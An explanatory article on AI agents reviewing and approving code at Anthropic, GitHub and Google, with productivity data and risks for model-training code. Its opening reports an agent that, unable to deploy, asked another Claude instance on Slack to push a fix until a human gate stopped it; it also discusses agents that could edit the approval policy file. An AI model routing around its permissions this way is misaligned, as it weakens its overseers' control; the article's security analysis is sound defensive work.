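After a model upgrade, the agent found a way around this. On its own initiative, it messaged another Claude instance that could write code on the company's Slack and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the change, as Anthropic had designed it to.

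Clinton concludes that a boundary has to limit what an agent can access and do, because neither instructions nor assumptions about the model's capabilities will reliably constrain it. Those limits have to cover access to other agents, since an agent that can't deploy code can still get it deployed, more slowly, by sending requests to one that can. The agent in this account was trying to get a repair into production, which is close to what its operators wanted, and nothing suggests that it meant to deceive anyone.

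Human review was essential here, but not every change in a pipeline gets it. If a risk classifier rated a similar fix as minor enough to skip human review, code that one agent requested and another wrote could reach customers after only automated checks. A team could prevent this by requiring human review of every change that an agent requests.

Conversations between agents on Slack have since become normal at Anthropic. Clinton recommends giving each agent a single-purpose identity with only the permissions its job requires, and having agents talk in the same channels as people. Every message, tool call and automated approval goes to a central security log, and the company treats its agents as a new type of insider threat.

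### Who may approve at other companies

Until recently, the companies that sell reviewer agents let only people approve pull requests. In March 2026 Anthropic announced that its reviewer would not approve them because that was "still a human call". GitHub gave its reviewer that ability in September (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026), and Anthropic gave it to Claude on 23 November (*Introducing Claude Ship*, 2026). By contrast, in Google's Office of the CTO, where people and agents work together as a team, people approve changes but can attach a condition (Boonstra, *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, 2026).

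| Pipeline | Who may approve | What blocks a merge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code team | No person, one or two, as the classifier decides; always a person for certain files | Failed CI, open findings from either review, a missing approval |
| Teams using GitHub's Copilot | People, and Copilot if the team turns this on | The team's own merge requirements |
| Teams using Claude Ship | People, and Claude where the team's policy file allows it | The team's own branch protections |
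| Google's Office of the CTO | People, who may approve on condition that the tests pass | Failed tests |

The two middle rows describe products, so customers decide how strict the gate is. Copilot now says in every review whether it thinks the pull request is ready to approve, but GitHub doesn't count that opinion towards the merge requirements. Copilot can also formally approve pull requests, but this is off by default. Anthropic's training course *AI in the PR review loop* teaches teams to require approval from a code owner so that a bot's approval can't be the deciding one. Manji's remedy for Bashi AI includes the same requirement.

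Cornelißen (2026) describes the three agents that make up Claude Ship. One reviews the change, another repairs failed checks and works through review comments, and the third reads a policy file to determine who still has to approve the change, and can approve it itself. Claude can therefore write, review, repair and approve the same pull request. This makes the policy file more important than any single review, since whoever can edit it controls whose approval a change needs.

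The version that a developer runs by hand has some protection against this kind of edit. According to Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, it will not commit pending changes to files that set rules, such as REVIEW.md or anything in the GitHub settings folder, so a developer has to commit those separately. It acts on comments from the developer, people who can write to the repository and Anthropic's GitHub app. If the developer adds another bot, the agent checks that bot's comments against the code before acting on them. Osmani also warns that a review on the developer's own machine doesn't read REVIEW.md, so if a team keeps its review criteria there, a change can pass the local review and still break the team's rules.

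Google's conditional approval removes the wait for a colleague to confirm that the tests passed. Boonstra's team works across time zones, so that wait could take 12 hours. But if a coding agent repairs failing tests overnight, the merged change may contain code that the approver has never seen. The approval should therefore cover only the commit that the approver read.

The team changed its rules after Boonstra tried to merge a very large feature. Reviewers couldn't follow it, so the team split it into a chain of pull requests that depended on one another. Reviewers approved some parts while others waited, and by the end of the week the main branch was broken and nobody could test the whole feature. Each pull request now comes with an AI-written guide to what changes, what might break and how risky it is. The guide may help reviewers find the important lines, but those who trust it could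 overlook whatever it leaves out. Boonstra gives no figures for either practice.

Companies also need to decide who is accountable for merged code. GitHub's position is that the developer who presses "Merge" is accountable, including for the parts a model wrote. The Claude Code team has a similar rule, "You land it, you own it". Such rules are harder to apply when an agent approves a change and an automated queue merges it, so in those cases a company needs to name an owner in advance.

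### More code without more finished work

Clinton cites gains at another company, Intercom, which makes customer-service software and automatically approves 19 percent of its pull requests. Its deployments doubled while downtime from breaking changes fell by 35 percent. Downtime is closer to what customers care about than reverts are. But this is another before-and-after comparison, and automatic approval alone is unlikely to explain the doubling because it applies to only 19 percent of pull requests.

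Companies that publish such results are probably not typical. Chen and Stratton, two Harvard economists, followed 718 firms through an analytics service that records engineers' activity. After adopting coding agents, the firms wrote about 30 percent more lines of code but did not resolve significantly more tasks in their tracking systems, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026). Reviewers requested almost twice as many changes per pull request, although pull requests were no larger. An updated version of the study covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August 2026 (Woodruff, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, 2026).

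If weak first drafts cause most of the delay, adding reviewers would not address the main cause, and the checks that the Claude Code team runs before a pull request exists would help more than faster approval at the end. But this study is observational, and firms may have tightened their approval rules after outages, which would also raise the number of requested changes. Waiting for a reviewer delayed work even before agents wrote most of the code. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the median wait for a first review in the company's internal projects was often measured in hours.

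The study also gives reason for caution about merge counts. A merge shows that a change passed the required checks, and a team can double its merges by splitting the same work into smaller changes. The Claude Code team's figures would be more informative alongside a count of finished features or resolved problems.

### When the pipeline builds an AI system

The measurements above come from product code, such as Anthropic's apps and its chat service. Neither Clinton nor the Claude Code team gives separate figures for the code that trains or evaluates models, and there are reasons to expect review to work less well there.

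A fault in a chat service usually produces an error, an alert or a complaint, but a run with faulty training or evaluation code may finish and return a believable number. For example, if an agent writes an evaluation that accidentally includes questions from the training data, the model's score goes up and nobody has a reason to revert the code. The MBPP tests that never ran their checks are a real example of an evaluation that failed without any visible error. A low revert rate in a research codebase could therefore mean that the code is good or that nobody has noticed its faults.

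Reverting a change also repairs less in research than in a product. Withdrawing a faulty version of the payment service protects new customers at once, although the company still has to refund earlier ones. When researchers correct a faulty evaluation, they are still left with the models they chose because of it and the later experiments that built on those models. A research pipeline needs a record of the exact code, data and evaluation behind each result, so that the team can tell which results to rerun when somebody finds a fault.

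The product can also be part of the pipeline that checks it. Willison reports that Anthropic's employees use new features of Claude Code before other users do. A faulty version could therefore affect the agents that would review its repair. A new model can replace the author agent, the reviewers and the voters at the same time. The team's collection of past incidents guards against a reviewer that gets worse at finding known kinds of bug. The team could not have used it to predict that an upgraded incident-response agent would start asking colleagues for help, because no earlier incident looked like that. If a team ran the old and new reviewers side by side for a while and had people read the cases where they disagreed, it would get some warning before every check in the pipeline depended on the new model.
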